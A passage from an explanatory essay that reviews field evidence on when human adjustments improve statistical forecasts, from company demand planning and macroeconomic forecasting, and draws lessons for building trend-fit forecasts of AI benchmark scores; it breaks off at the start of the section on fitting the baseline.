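# Judgmental adjustment of statistical forecasts and its use in predicting AI benchmark scores

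## What company demand forecasts show about overriding a model

Companies that make or sell goods forecast demand for each product, usually every month or every week, to decide how much to produce and stock. At many of them, software applies a fixed rule to past sales to produce a statistical baseline, and demand planners then change the figures they disagree with. The company keeps both numbers and soon learns what it actually sold, so anyone with access to its files can check whether thousands of these judgmental adjustments made the forecasts more or less accurate.

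Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, did this for four companies and more than 60,000 forecasts. In three of the four, the adjustments increased accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it, and upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. The detailed figures below come from the working-paper version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*. They support the finding about direction, but the finding about size applies more narrowly than it sounds.

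### Four companies, 66,068 forecasts

Three of the companies were manufacturers (of pharmaceuticals, food and household cleaning products) that forecast monthly. The fourth was a national retailer that forecast weekly, and the researchers had its data for two groups of products. For every product and period, they collected the baseline, the planners' final forecast and the actual sales. The adjustment is the final forecast minus the baseline. All the forecasts were for the next month or week. The researchers left out cases with sales or baselines below ten units, and cases in which either forecast was zero.

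The companies produced their baseline forecasts with variants of exponential smoothing (a weighted average of past sales in which recent periods count for more) or with Focus forecasting, which tries several simple rules and keeps whichever did best recently. Fildes and colleagues judged these methods far from best practice, and none of the companies had tuned its software properly. Forecasting, marketing, production and sales staff then met to review the figures alongside promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and news of customers. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), a summary of the project for practitioners, reports that the pharmaceutical company held 17 such meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours.

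The share of forecasts that planners changed varied widely between companies. Planners changed 92% of 2,360 forecasts at the food company, 63% of 5,165 at the pharmaceutical company and 61% of 2,803 at the household products company. The retailer's four planners, who had more than 26,000 forecasts to get through every week, changed 14% of 12,400 forecasts in one product group and 8% of 43,340 in the other. Most of the forecasts came from the retailer, so the share over the whole data set is only 19%. Fildes and Goodwin give an average of 75%, which cannot be the pooled share and is much closer to the manufacturers' rates.

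When planners changed a forecast, they changed it a lot. The median increase was 20.2% of the baseline at the manufacturers and 32.6% at the retailer, and the median cut was 13.8% and 26.6%, respectively. The mean increase was near 60% for both, well above the median, because some increases were very large.

### Upward and downward changes

Fildes and colleagues scored the forecasts by absolute percentage error, the gap between forecast and actual sales as a share of actual sales. They reported its mean, after trimming 2% of outlying values, and its median. In the accuracy analysis, they pooled the three manufacturers and compared them with the retailer.

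| Planners' change | Forecasts | Mean error: baseline | Mean error: final | Median error: baseline | Median error: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

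Cutting the baseline reduced the error everywhere, on both measures. Raising it doubled the error at the retailer. At the manufacturers the two measures disagree about upward changes: the median error fell by 2.6 percentage points and the mean rose by 10.5. A modest number of enormous increases that came to nothing would produce exactly this pattern, and Fildes and colleagues read it that way. (Which error measure deserves trust in such data is a dispute of its own.)

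Fildes and Goodwin report that adjustments improved the mean error by 3.6 points outside the retailer. The table shows that this is the average of a 20-point gain on the forecasts that planners lowered and a 10-point loss on those they raised. A ban on upward changes would have brought an improvement of about 9 points across all the forecasts that the manufacturers' planners adjusted, more than double what they achieved. Fildes and Goodwin put the improvement from such a ban at over 20 points, but that figure holds only for the lowered forecasts.

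Any single adjustment can go wrong in two ways, and a ratio that Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, introduced some years later makes them easy to see. Write B for the baseline, F for the final forecast and A for the actual outcome. Then

β = (F − B) / (A − B)

is the share of the baseline's error that the planner removed. A β of 1 is a perfect adjustment. Between 0 and 1 the planner moved the right way but not far enough, and the forecast still improved. Between 1 and 2 the planner went too far and nevertheless ended up closer than the baseline. Above 2 the overshoot was so large that the baseline was better, and below 0 the planner moved the wrong way, which always makes things worse. The final error divided by the baseline's error equals |1 − β|.

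At the manufacturers, 34.4% of upward changes and 28.3% of downward changes were in the wrong direction. At the retailer, the figures were 50.6% and 20.5%, so its planners' upward changes were in the right direction about as often as chance would predict. Wrong-way increases at the manufacturers raised the error by a mean of 44 percentage points and a median of 22.

Wrong-way changes might be errors of timing, as when a promotion works a month later than the planner expected. If so, planners should mostly be right in the period after a wrong-way change. Fildes and colleagues found that at the manufacturers, 33.0% of the adjustments that followed a wrong-way change also went the wrong way. For upward adjustments, the figure was 43.3%.

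The manufacturers' planners were generally right that the forecasts they raised were too low, but they raised them about twice as far as they should have. At the median, the baseline was 9.8% too low before they raised it, and the adjusted forecast was 9.4% too high. Their cuts were about the right size, changing a baseline that was 14.0% too high into a forecast that was 2.2% too low. The retailer's planners raised forecasts that had no bias and left them 39.2% too high.

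A regression supports the same conclusion. Fildes and colleagues used actual sales to estimate how much of each adjustment a forecaster should keep. The estimates were 45% of an increase and 99% of a cut for the manufacturers, and 27% of an increase and 62% of a cut for the retailer. They also tested each company separately for bias. Final forecasts were too high at all of them, by a negligible amount at the pharmaceutical and food companies, more at the household products company and most at the retailer.

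Some of the planners' apparent skill in these data may also come from correcting a poor baseline, as Fildes and colleagues themselves suggest. At the retailer, the no-change forecast, which repeats the last figure, beat both the baseline and the planners' version in every group of forecasts. At the manufacturers, on the forecasts that planners raised, the baseline had a mean error of 29.1%, compared with 39.8% for the no-change forecast, but the planners' increases erased nearly all of that advantage.

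### How small is small?

Fildes and colleagues counted an adjustment as small if it was below the median for that company and direction, so the finding that small adjustments do harm covers more than changes of one or two percent. At a typical manufacturer, a planner who raised a forecast by 15% had made a small adjustment.

These smaller changes were less often in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 55% of increases below the median size were in the right direction, compared with 74% of larger ones. For cuts, the figures were 63% and 79%. At the retailer, 36% of smaller increases and 61% of larger ones were in the right direction, as were 77% of smaller cuts and 82% of larger ones.

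An adjustment of 5% of the baseline can add at most 5% of the baseline to the error, though that can be a larger share of actual sales if sales collapse. Fildes and Goodwin accept that small changes "can do relatively little harm" and object mainly that planners waste time on them. When they sorted one manufacturer's adjustments into four groups by size, larger adjustments tended to reduce the median error more, and cuts reduced it much more than increases did. They call this firm typical of the three manufacturers.

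If small adjustments made forecasts less accurate, forbidding them would improve accuracy. Fildes and colleagues tested this by cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments in data they had held back from the rest of the analysis.

| Planners' change | Mean error: all changes kept | Mean error: smallest half cancelled | Median error: all changes kept | Median error: smallest half cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
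| Manufacturers, upward | 42.5% | 45.1% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 29.8% | 36.0% | 18.3% | 18.4% |
| Retailer, upward | 47.7% | 47.3% | 41.8% | 35.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 23.6% | 27.0% | 19.4% | 21.3% |

Cancelling small increases reduced median error by 1.7 points at the manufacturers and 6.2 at the retailer. Cancelling small cuts improved neither median nor mean error. Mean error got worse in three of the four groups. The researchers concluded that preventing small adjustments in either direction is unlikely to improve accuracy, because many small cuts were correct in direction but too small, and the serious damage came from large increases, which such a rule would still allow.

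Small increases, defined as those up to about a fifth of the baseline, were unreliable, and skipping them would have slightly improved the typical forecast. But the working paper does not support a general rule against small changes. The published article's statement that smaller adjustments "often damaged accuracy" is compatible with this, because adjustments can reduce accuracy often but only slightly each time.

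### Size as a trace of information

Larger changes do better because they are usually based on stronger evidence. Suppose one planner learns that a large customer has cancelled its order and correctly halves the forecast, while another has a feeling that the market is weak and cuts the forecast by 4%. The first cut is larger merely because the evidence for it is stronger. Fildes and Goodwin add that big changes take courage, because senior managers will remember them if they fail, so planners tend to make them only with good grounds. Small changes are either tweaks or hedges, made when a planner has heard something but doesn't quite believe it.

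Making an adjustment larger therefore does not in itself improve it. Doubling an adjustment does not change its direction, and if the direction is wrong, it doubles the harm. The regression weights are consistent with this. If size itself helped, the best weights would have been above 1, meaning that planners should have made larger changes. The best weights were 1 or lower, and far lower for increases.

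Another, more mundane reason is that an adjustment can only remove error that the baseline contains. The forecasts that the manufacturers' planners lowered had a mean baseline error of 46.9%, so there was a lot of error to remove, and planners naturally make large changes to absurd figures.

One weakness of the argument from information is that the researchers never saw the information. They used the size of a change as a stand-in for the reliability of the information behind it, on the plausible assumption that planners make smaller changes when they are unsure. Three of the four companies' systems had a field for notes on the reasons for a change, but planners filled it in so patchily that they could not use it to explain their own past adjustments. Franses and Legerstee complain more generally, in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, that forecasting researchers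 have long asked experts to record what they do and why, but such records hardly exist.

The latest change in sales offers a little indirect evidence. Adjustments in the same direction as that change reduced the median error by 6.1 points after a rise and 12.1 after a fall. Adjustments in the opposite direction, which damp the change, made little difference either way. Fildes and colleagues conjecture that the event the planner had in mind was already visible in the data and continued into the next period.

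However, having a definite reason for an override does not ensure that it improves the forecast. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) describes a study by Trapero and colleagues of a household products manufacturer whose planners had important information about coming promotions. They made large changes because of it, which severely reduced accuracy. The promotions were real, but the planners misjudged their effect on sales. A student thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add* (2018), likewise found that larger upward revisions reduced accuracy. Larger changes seem to bring larger benefits mainly when they lower the forecast.

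### Pharmaceutical products in 37 countries

Planners did worse in a different collection of forecasts, which Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee have studied over several papers. It covers pharmaceutical products in seven categories, and local managers in dozens of countries adjusted the forecasts. Franses and Legerstee first found, in *Does experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts contribute to forecast quality?* (2007), that the forecasts were about equally good with and without the experts' changes. They later found, in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010), that the experts' versions were equally good at best and more often worse, because the experts gave too much weight to their own contribution.

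Franses and Legerstee (2009) also found, in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, that planners' adjustments were largely predictable. Adjustments made in response to news should be hard to predict, because news is. The best predictor was the forecaster's own earlier adjustment, which carried about three times as much weight as the model's past errors. Someone who had added 10% last month was likely to add something again.

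Petropoulos and colleagues studied 18,192 adjustments to forecasts for the 774 products in this collection that had complete monthly records from October 2004 to October 2006. Only 49% of the adjustments improved the forecast, and overall the experts' errors were 2.1% larger than the baseline's. Larger adjustments did worse, the reverse of the pattern at the four companies. Adjustments below the median size left the error practically unchanged, at 0.999 times the baseline's. The error was 1.011 times the baseline's for adjustments between the median and the 75th percentile, and 1.070 times for the largest quarter.

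Petropoulos and colleagues measured the size of an adjustment against the variability of each product's baseline and didn't separate increases from cuts, so the comparison with the four companies is loose. The reversal still needs explaining, and the result of the previous month's adjustment explains most of it. They define a "big loss" as an adjustment with β below −1 or above 3, which means it more than doubled the baseline's error. Big losses made up 25.4% of all adjustments. The largest changes made the error 33% bigger than the baseline's when the previous adjustment had been a big loss, but left it almost unchanged (a ratio of 0.997) when it had not.

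After a big loss, these planners tended to make another large change, in the opposite direction to the one their last error suggested. For example, a planner whose increase had proved far too high tended to raise the next forecast again. Going by the counts in the paper, about 33% of the adjustments made after a big loss were also big losses, compared with 23% of the rest.

Petropoulos and colleagues considered three sensible reasons for the planners' adjustments, and the data supported none of them. Planners might have aimed high on purpose because running out of a drug is worse than having too much, but 42% of the changes were cuts, and a steady preference for surplus would produce steady moderate increases rather than occasional large ones. They might have expected an unusual month to be offset by the next, but the baseline's errors just before a big loss were, if anything, slightly smaller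 than usual. They might have been anticipating an event that kept slipping by a month, but then the baseline should have done badly in the period after two big losses, when the event finally arrived, and it did better than average. The remaining explanation was that planners made large changes based on unreliable information and kept trusting it after it had proved wrong. Simply leaving the baseline alone for one month after each big loss would have turned the overall 2.1% deterioration into a 1.1% improvement.

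*Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) found that experts were less accurate than the model at every forecast horizon, but that the gap was smallest at distant horizons. In the cases where experts did significantly better than the model, they also did best at distant horizons. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) found that the experts who deserved the most weight had more experience and departed only modestly from the model. This is in tension with advice to make either large changes or none.

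The quality of the baseline forecasts is a likelier explanation than the industry for why planners added value at three of the four companies but not in the 37-country data. The industry can't be the whole explanation, since a study by Syntetos and colleagues, also on pharmaceutical data, found that adjustments improved accuracy and reduced inventory costs. The software behind the 37-country data chose the best of several statistical methods for each product and could revise the choice as new sales came in, while the four companies used crude methods that nobody had tuned. A bad forecast is easier to improve than a decent one. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two sets of companies differ in many other ways.

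### Later field data

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) is the broadest test so far, applying the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. "Forecast value added" is the change in accuracy from the baseline forecast to the final one. Adjustment typically improved accuracy and bias for "only just over half" of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually improved them, particularly when they were large.

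That confirms the 2009 finding about the direction of adjustments, but limits the finding about their size to downward adjustments. The new study offers less support for the standard justification for letting planners intervene, which is that they can use relevant information the algorithm lacks. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners used such information effectively. They seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. Using a statistical procedure to remove the planners' habitual bias did improve the forecasts.

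The data sets vary widely around the average of "just over half". Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite an earlier version of the six-study analysis and give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvement in forecast value added (presumably the share of products that improved). A particular company's practice therefore matters more than any general rate. They also describe a 2019 field study by Van den Broeke and colleagues, which tracked adjustments as the date of sale approached. Late changes were larger and more often upward, and they did not reliably improve accuracy. Forecasters should have better information closer to the sale, but apparently they are also under more pressure.

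Baselines have also changed since 2009. A machine-learning model can include promotions, prices and holidays, which planners at the four companies used to correct for by hand. If the model already accounts for a promotion, a planner who raises the forecast because of it counts the promotion twice. Fahimnia and colleagues cite work by Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes (2023) in which forecasters using models that included promotions often misread the information, adjusted too much and lost accuracy. The gains from adjustment should shrink as baselines include more of what planners know, so the 2009 result that adjustments helped on average at three of the four companies is a favorable case.

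### Causes that belong to companies

Some of what went wrong in these companies had little to do with forecasting ability, most clearly at the retailer. Fildes and Goodwin looked into why its planners had doubled the error of their own software and found that the planners were often not trying to predict sales. Given a baseline of 500 units, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. They called this number a forecast, but it was a decision about how much to stock. That was a reasonable kind of decision, though nobody had calculated how much cover the company needed. Scoring the number as a prediction is unfair to the planners, so the retailer's figures for upward adjustments in the table above are poor evidence about human judgment.

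People can fall into the same confusion even when they are trying to avoid it. Fahimnia and colleagues report earlier laboratory work in which forecasters raised their predictions because of the target service level (the share of time a product must be in stock), even though they were told to ignore it and rewarded for accuracy. In a survey they cite, 63.9% of forecasters thought that forecasting too low was more costly than forecasting too high.

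Sales targets and company politics also influence forecasts. According to the thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, many upward revisions come from pressure to hit financial goals, which leads people to raise the forecast to match the plan. In a multinational that Fildes studied in the 1990s, 92% of forecasters thought that organizational politics influenced their forecasts. Optimism about promotions has a similar source, since the people who tell the planner about a campaign are the people who designed it. Fildes and Goodwin advise planners to beware of the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

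Finally, planners want to be seen working. Fildes and Goodwin thought that planners made some of the smallest changes to show that someone had looked at the forecast. A consultant told them that review meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early and tend to approve later ones as they are, once people feel they have done enough to justify the meeting. This is an anecdote, but it is consistent with the habitual adjustments that Franses and Legerstee found.

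The finding that upward adjustments do worse than downward ones depends heavily on pressures, such as the need to stock a warehouse or meet a sales quota, that don't affect people who forecast AI benchmark scores (the results of AI systems on standard tests). It would be a mistake to conclude from it that raising a benchmark's trend forecast is more suspect than lowering it. Everyone in a company hopes for higher demand, but some AI forecasters would welcome fast progress and others dread it. A forecaster's reputation can also suffer as easily from looking slow as from looking credulous.

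Some of the planners' other mistakes would also apply to forecasting benchmark scores. Planners found explanations for every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones, and forecasters may be tempted to do the same with a benchmark that has a dozen data points. They held on to a belief after it had led to a big loss. They also distrusted old data without checking it. Forecasters at one company never fitted their methods to figures more than three years old because "back then the trends were different", and Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that anyone had tested this. Some baselines were fitted to only the last six months of sales, which was too little data for the method to have much chance of working well, so the planners had weakened the baseline before they adjusted it.

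## What macroeconomic forecasts show about overriding a model

Economists who forecast growth, inflation and unemployment routinely override their models, and unlike demand planners they don't have to stock shelves or meet sales targets. At central banks, government planning offices and commercial forecasting firms, the statistical baseline usually comes from a macroeconomic model, a set of equations estimated on past data that link variables such as income, spending, prices and interest rates. Solving the equations forward gives a path for each variable, often over the next two years. Staff then change the parts of each path they don't believe. *Evaluating the role judgment plays in forecast accuracy* (1993) describes published forecasts as depending heavily on the forecaster's judgment.

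Forecasters often make these changes by adding a term, called an add factor, to an equation. Suppose an equation predicts consumer spending from income, and its predictions have been too low for two quarters in a row. By default, the model assumes its future errors will be zero. The forecaster can instead add half a percent to spending in each of the next few quarters and solve the model again. Output, employment and imports also change, because their equations depend on spending, so a single adjustment can alter dozens of forecasts.

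*Modeling Judgment in Macroeconomic Forecasts* points out that outsiders usually see only the final forecast, not the size of the adjustment. This makes it hard to learn from an error, since either the model or the judgment could be at fault. The most direct evidence comes from two sets of forecasts, one American and one Dutch, for which researchers had both the model's forecast and the adjusted one.

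### The same model with and without judgment

*The role of judgment in macroeconomic forecasting accuracy* (McNees, 1990) compares mechanical and published forecasts from four prominent US forecasters, covering 21 variables over three years. The mechanical forecasts carried recent errors forward by a fixed rule, so any further change in the published forecasts was the forecaster's own. The paper counts how often the published forecast was closer to the outcome, and also compares root mean squared error (RMSE), which penalizes large misses heavily.

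| | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that judgment improved, all variables | 62% | 57% | 58% |
| Short-term interest rates | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| Real gross national product (GNP) | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| GNP price index | 59% | 72% | 85% |
| Imports | 36% | 28% | 44% |
| Forecaster-variable pairs with lower RMSE after judgment | 54 of 71 | 48 of 71 | 45 of 71 |

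The one-quarter figure is based on 841 forecasts and is statistically reliable. The figures for longer horizons are much less reliable, because three years contain few two-year periods and these overlap.

McNees measured each adjustment by the share of the model's error it removed, the same ratio as the β that Petropoulos and colleagues later used for company forecasts. At one quarter ahead, 26% of the adjustments went in the wrong direction, similar to the rate for the manufacturers' cuts and lower than the rate for their increases. Another 46% went in the right direction but not far enough, 17% overshot but still helped, and 11% overshot so far that the model's own forecast would have been more accurate. A smaller adjustment would therefore have been more accurate in 54% of cases.

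He also estimated the weight that each forecaster should have given to the adjustments for each variable. At the one-quarter horizon, 32 of these weights were noticeably below 1 and 13 were noticeably above it. His test for "noticeably" was lenient, but the imbalance was greater under a stricter one. The forecasters gave too much weight to their own views, even though they were trained professionals with strong reasons to be accurate. Two of the four were responsible for most of the excess.

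Experts at the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), a government institute, revise the output of a large model before publication. In *One model and various experts*, Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser (2011) reconstructed the pure model forecasts for 1997 to 2008. The experts' revised forecasts were far more accurate, particularly at short horizons. They were also more often unbiased than the model's forecasts, which were biased for a range of variables.

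Like many demand planners, the Dutch experts raised forecasts more often than they lowered them, but accuracy still improved. Their adjustments could not be predicted from their earlier ones, unlike those of the pharmaceutical managers Franses and Legerstee studied, which suggests that the Dutch experts were responding to news. However, the size of an adjustment depended on the model's forecast, so part of the experts' contribution was probably to correct a known fault in the model. In an earlier comparison at the same bureau, Kranendonk and Franses (2007) found that expertise improved the fit for almost all of the ten variables they examined.

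### Judgment against somebody else's model

Researchers have more often compared judgmental forecasts with a separate model. These comparisons have longer records, but they are weaker evidence about overriding because the forecaster may have started from a better model. McNees compared the average error of four well-known adjusted forecasts with the errors of three models whose owners did not adjust the output. The simplest, the benchmark model, used equations with a single variable each. The second, a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), predicted several variables from the recent past of all of them. The third, built by the economist Ray Fair, relied on economic theory and needed assumptions about matters such as government spending. In the table, 100 means equal accuracy and a lower number means the adjusted forecasts had smaller errors.

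| Model and period | Variable | One quarter | Four quarters | Eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 1976–89 | Real GNP | 78 | 88 | – |
| Benchmark, 1976–89 | Price index | 86 | 94 | – |
| BVAR, 1980–89 | Real GNP | 90 | 107 | 83 |
| BVAR, 1980–89 | Unemployment | 80 | 107 | 128 |
| BVAR, 1980–89 | Price index | 84 | 51 | 47 |
| Fair, 1983–89 | Real GNP | 99 | 109 | 136 |
| Fair, 1983–89 | Unemployment | 68 | 74 | 97 |
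| Fair, 1983–89 | Price index | 103 | 88 | 82 |

For output and unemployment, the accuracy of the adjusted forecasts relative to the model mostly fell as the horizon lengthened, and in several cases the model ended up more accurate. For prices, the accuracy of the adjusted forecasts improved with the horizon relative to two of the three models. McNees also found this pattern for prices when comparing forecasters with their own models.

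Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), in *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?*, also found that judgment did well at forecasting inflation. They compared surveys of expected US inflation with time-series models, regressions on economic activity and models based on bond yields. The surveys forecast inflation over the coming year best, and combining them with the models' forecasts improved accuracy little.

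*Evaluating CPB's Forecasts* (Franses, 2014) compared the Dutch bureau's adjusted forecasts for 1971 to 2007 with forecasts from simple equations that predict each variable from its own past. The bureau was significantly more accurate for seven of ten variables. But averaging the two sets of forecasts improved on the bureau's own for four of the ten, so the experts had not used all the information in the variables' past values. Franses suggests that they might do better to adjust a simple model than their own very large one.

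### Why knowing the present helps less with distance

Official statistics arrive late. In mid-May, a forecaster may have only a preliminary figure for first-quarter output and none for the second quarter, but already has interest rates up to the previous day, the latest monthly prices and weekly claims for unemployment benefits. The forecaster can use these data, which a quarterly model usually cannot, so the forecast for the current quarter becomes partly a measurement. Economists call such an estimate a nowcast.

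How far the advantage carries forward depends on the series. In the simplest case, each period's value equals the last one plus an unpredictable change of variance σ², and the model's data stop one period before the present. To forecast h periods ahead, a forecaster who knows today's value faces h unpredictable changes, and the model faces h + 1. The forecaster's typical error, as a fraction of the model's, is

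√(h / (h + 1)).

That makes the error 29% smaller one period ahead, 11% smaller four periods ahead and 6% smaller eight periods ahead. The forecaster's information about the present still helps, but later surprises cause most of the error at longer horizons. The benefit fades even faster for a growth rate, because one quarter's growth is a weak guide to growth a year later. If 40% of a surprise in growth carries over from each quarter to the next, less than 3% of it remains after four quarters.

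In McNees's comparison with the benchmark model, the advantage of the adjusted forecasts shrank as the horizon lengthened. Averaged over its variables, their errors in forecasting cumulative change since the forecast date were 20% smaller than the model's at one quarter, then 14%, 11% and 9% smaller at longer horizons. McNees adds that the benchmark model forecast the change within single quarters as well as anyone. He must mean quarters after the first, since the two measures are the same for the first quarter. An advantage in the first quarter alone would produce this result, because every cumulative change includes that quarter.

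Results for individual variables are mostly consistent with the idea that judgment helps when forecasters have fresh data. Forecasters improved 90% of their short-term interest rate forecasts for the current quarter, when they could look the rates up, and 60% of those for two years out. They did worse than their models on imports and inventories, for which few reliable current data existed. But fresh data can't fully explain the results, because judgment hardly helped with the money supply, for which figures came out weekly, and helped a lot with profits, for which figures came out late. The decline in improvement at longer horizons in McNees's data also came entirely from two of the four forecasters. The other two improved their long-range forecasts at least as often as their short-range ones.

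Inflation is the main exception. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared a large set of methods and found that judgmental forecasts beat the models, often by a wide margin. They then built a very simple forecast by drawing a smooth path from the surveys' estimate of inflation in the current quarter to their long-run expectation. It did about as well as the full survey forecasts and at least as well as any model. So forecasters added value by knowing where inflation was and where it would settle, while their views about the quarters in between added little. A model fitted to the high inflation of the 1970s could easily be wrong about where inflation would settle, which may be why judgment helped more at longer horizons in McNees's price forecasts.

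A study of the Federal Reserve gives another result that runs against the usual pattern. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, a working paper published in revised form in 2000, compared its staff's forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with commercial ones. They regressed the commercial forecaster's error on the gap between the two forecasts:

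commercial error = α + β × (Federal Reserve forecast − commercial forecast) + noise

Here β is a regression weight, not the ratio used for individual adjustments. If β is 0, the Federal Reserve's forecast adds nothing to the commercial one. If it is 1, someone who has both should ignore the commercial one. For inflation beyond the current quarter, the estimates were typically between 1 and 1.5. They were smaller for the current quarter, and when Romer and Romer accounted for two or three commercial forecasts at once, the Federal Reserve's current-quarter forecast added essentially nothing.

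An advantage that came from a better view of the present should be greatest in the current quarter. But the staff and the forecasters they were compared with all used judgment and could see the same monthly price data, so neither group had much to gain on the other there. Romer and Romer think the staff were better at interpreting public information and had far more resources to do it. For output, the staff did have a large advantage in the current quarter, perhaps because the Federal Reserve compiles the index of industrial production.

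The staff's advantage at longer horizons did not last. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* repeated the comparison for 1992 to 2001, a calm decade for the US economy, and found that the staff were more accurate only for inflation over a very short horizon. Both the staff and the commercial forecasters also lost much of their lead over naive benchmarks.

### Judgment about the range of outcomes

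Central banks publish ranges as well as single figures, and judgment has a poorer record on the ranges. Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021), in *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, studied professional forecasters' probability distributions for UK growth and inflation. They used entropic tilting, which changes a statistical model's distribution as little as possible while making its mean, variance (width) or skew (lopsidedness) match the forecasters'. This let them test each part of the judgment separately.

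Galvão and colleagues found the statistical distributions "hard to beat" overall. Adjusting them to match the forecasters' mean tended to improve accuracy at short horizons and when the economy was unusually uncertain. Matching the forecasters' variance made short-horizon forecasts worse, though it could improve estimates of the risk of extreme outcomes further ahead. Incorporating their views on skew generally made forecasts worse.

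Clements (2018), in *Are macroeconomic density forecasts informative?*, compared probabilities from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with an even easier benchmark, which assumes that uncertainty is always at its past average. The combined survey forecasts did no better than this benchmark for either growth or inflation at the shortest horizons, where they should have beaten it easily because forecasters know the most about current conditions. That knowledge apparently does not help forecasters judge how uncertain to be.

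*When growth at risk hits the fan* compared the Bank of England's fan charts, which show the range of outcomes its policy committee expects, with statistical models designed to estimate the risk of very low growth. The models were better at estimating that risk, the fan charts were better around the center of the distribution, and a simple combination beat both.

### After a break

The theoretical case for judgment is strongest when the economy changes in a way that the model's data do not reflect. An equation that has started to predict too low will keep doing so until someone re-estimates or adjusts it. One remedy, which economists call an intercept correction, is to add the latest error to the next forecast.

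Suppose that an equation's errors are independent with variance σ², and that their average has just shifted from zero to δ. Without a correction, the next forecast has an expected squared error of δ² + σ². Adding the latest error to the forecast removes the shift but brings in that error's noise, so the expected squared error becomes 2σ². The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than σ, and a forecaster who corrects after every miss will mostly be reacting to noise. With σ at 1, a shift of 3 gives an expected squared error of 10 without the correction and 2 with it, while a shift of 0.5 gives 1.25 without it and 2 with it.

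Evidence from past upheavals moderately favors judgment. *How Informative are the Subjective Density Forecasts of Macroeconomists?* reports that experts' probability forecasts improved relative to simple benchmarks during a period of macroeconomic volatility. In the study by Galvão and colleagues, judgment about skew improved forecasts only after the Great Recession, when the risk of very low growth had receded and forecasters' estimates reflected this sooner than the models' did.

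The pandemic was a far larger break. UK output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020, far more than in any quarter of the postwar data used to estimate the models. In April, forecasters already knew that governments had closed shops and restaurants, so they could lower their estimates for the current quarter weeks before any quarterly figures showed the effect. They were much worse at predicting the recovery. In June 2020, Federal Reserve policymakers' median projection for US unemployment at the end of the year was 9.3%, but the actual rate was below 7%.

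The same projections can be roughly tested against the inflation that followed. The table compares the median projection made each December for the next year with a no-change forecast, which repeats that December's figure for the year just ending. The outcome is the policymakers' own figure a year later.

| Year | Policymakers' projection | No-change forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
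| 2022 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 5.6% | 2.8% |

Both forecasts missed the surge in 2021. The policymakers' judgment was much less accurate than the no-change forecast in 2022, when they expected inflation to fall quickly, and much more accurate in 2023, when it did fall. Over the three years, the average miss was almost the same, 2.3 points for the policymakers and 2.4 for the no-change forecast. Three years are too few to show which method is better. Policymakers also assume in these projections that they will set interest rates appropriately, so a projected return toward their 2% target partly reflects what they intend. The belief that inflation would settle near 2% was the kind of long-run knowledge that had served forecasters well in earlier decades. It eventually proved right again, but forecasters couldn't use it to predict when inflation would fall.

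By December 2021 the policymakers had raised their figure for 2021 from 1.8% to 5.3%, because most of the year's data were in. They raised their projection for 2022 far less, which was too little given what they had learned from the 2021 data. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), which discusses a review of the Bank of England's forecasting, still stresses the importance of judgment, along with using several forecasts rather than one.

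### What carries over to benchmark scores

A forecaster of an AI benchmark has extra information when they know the current best score before it enters the trend data, for example because a developer has just announced it. The best published score cannot fall, so a new high raises the starting point for forecasts of every later date. Knowing it will remove much of the error in a forecast for next month but much less in a forecast for next year, because most of what determines next year's score has not happened yet.

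Specific knowledge about the future can also justify an adjustment, as the inflation forecasts show, but only if it concerns something that constrains the outcome, such as a central bank's target. A general feeling that next year will be fast or slow has no such basis. When experienced forecasters adjusted their models' forecasts of US real GNP two years ahead, the adjustments improved the forecasts exactly half the time.

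## Fitting a trend baseline to an AI benchmark

Demand planners and central bank staff start from a forecast that a computer has already produced. Anyone forecasting an AI benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually has to build one first. Forecasters normally predict the best published score, which is the highest credible score any system has reached by a given date. A trend-fit baseline is a line or curve fitted to past scores and extended forward. The steps, in order, are to collect the best scores by date, choose a scale, choose which part of the past to fit, fit the line or curve, extend it, attach an interval, and run the same rule on earlier dates to see how well it would have done.

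### From a list of scores to a line

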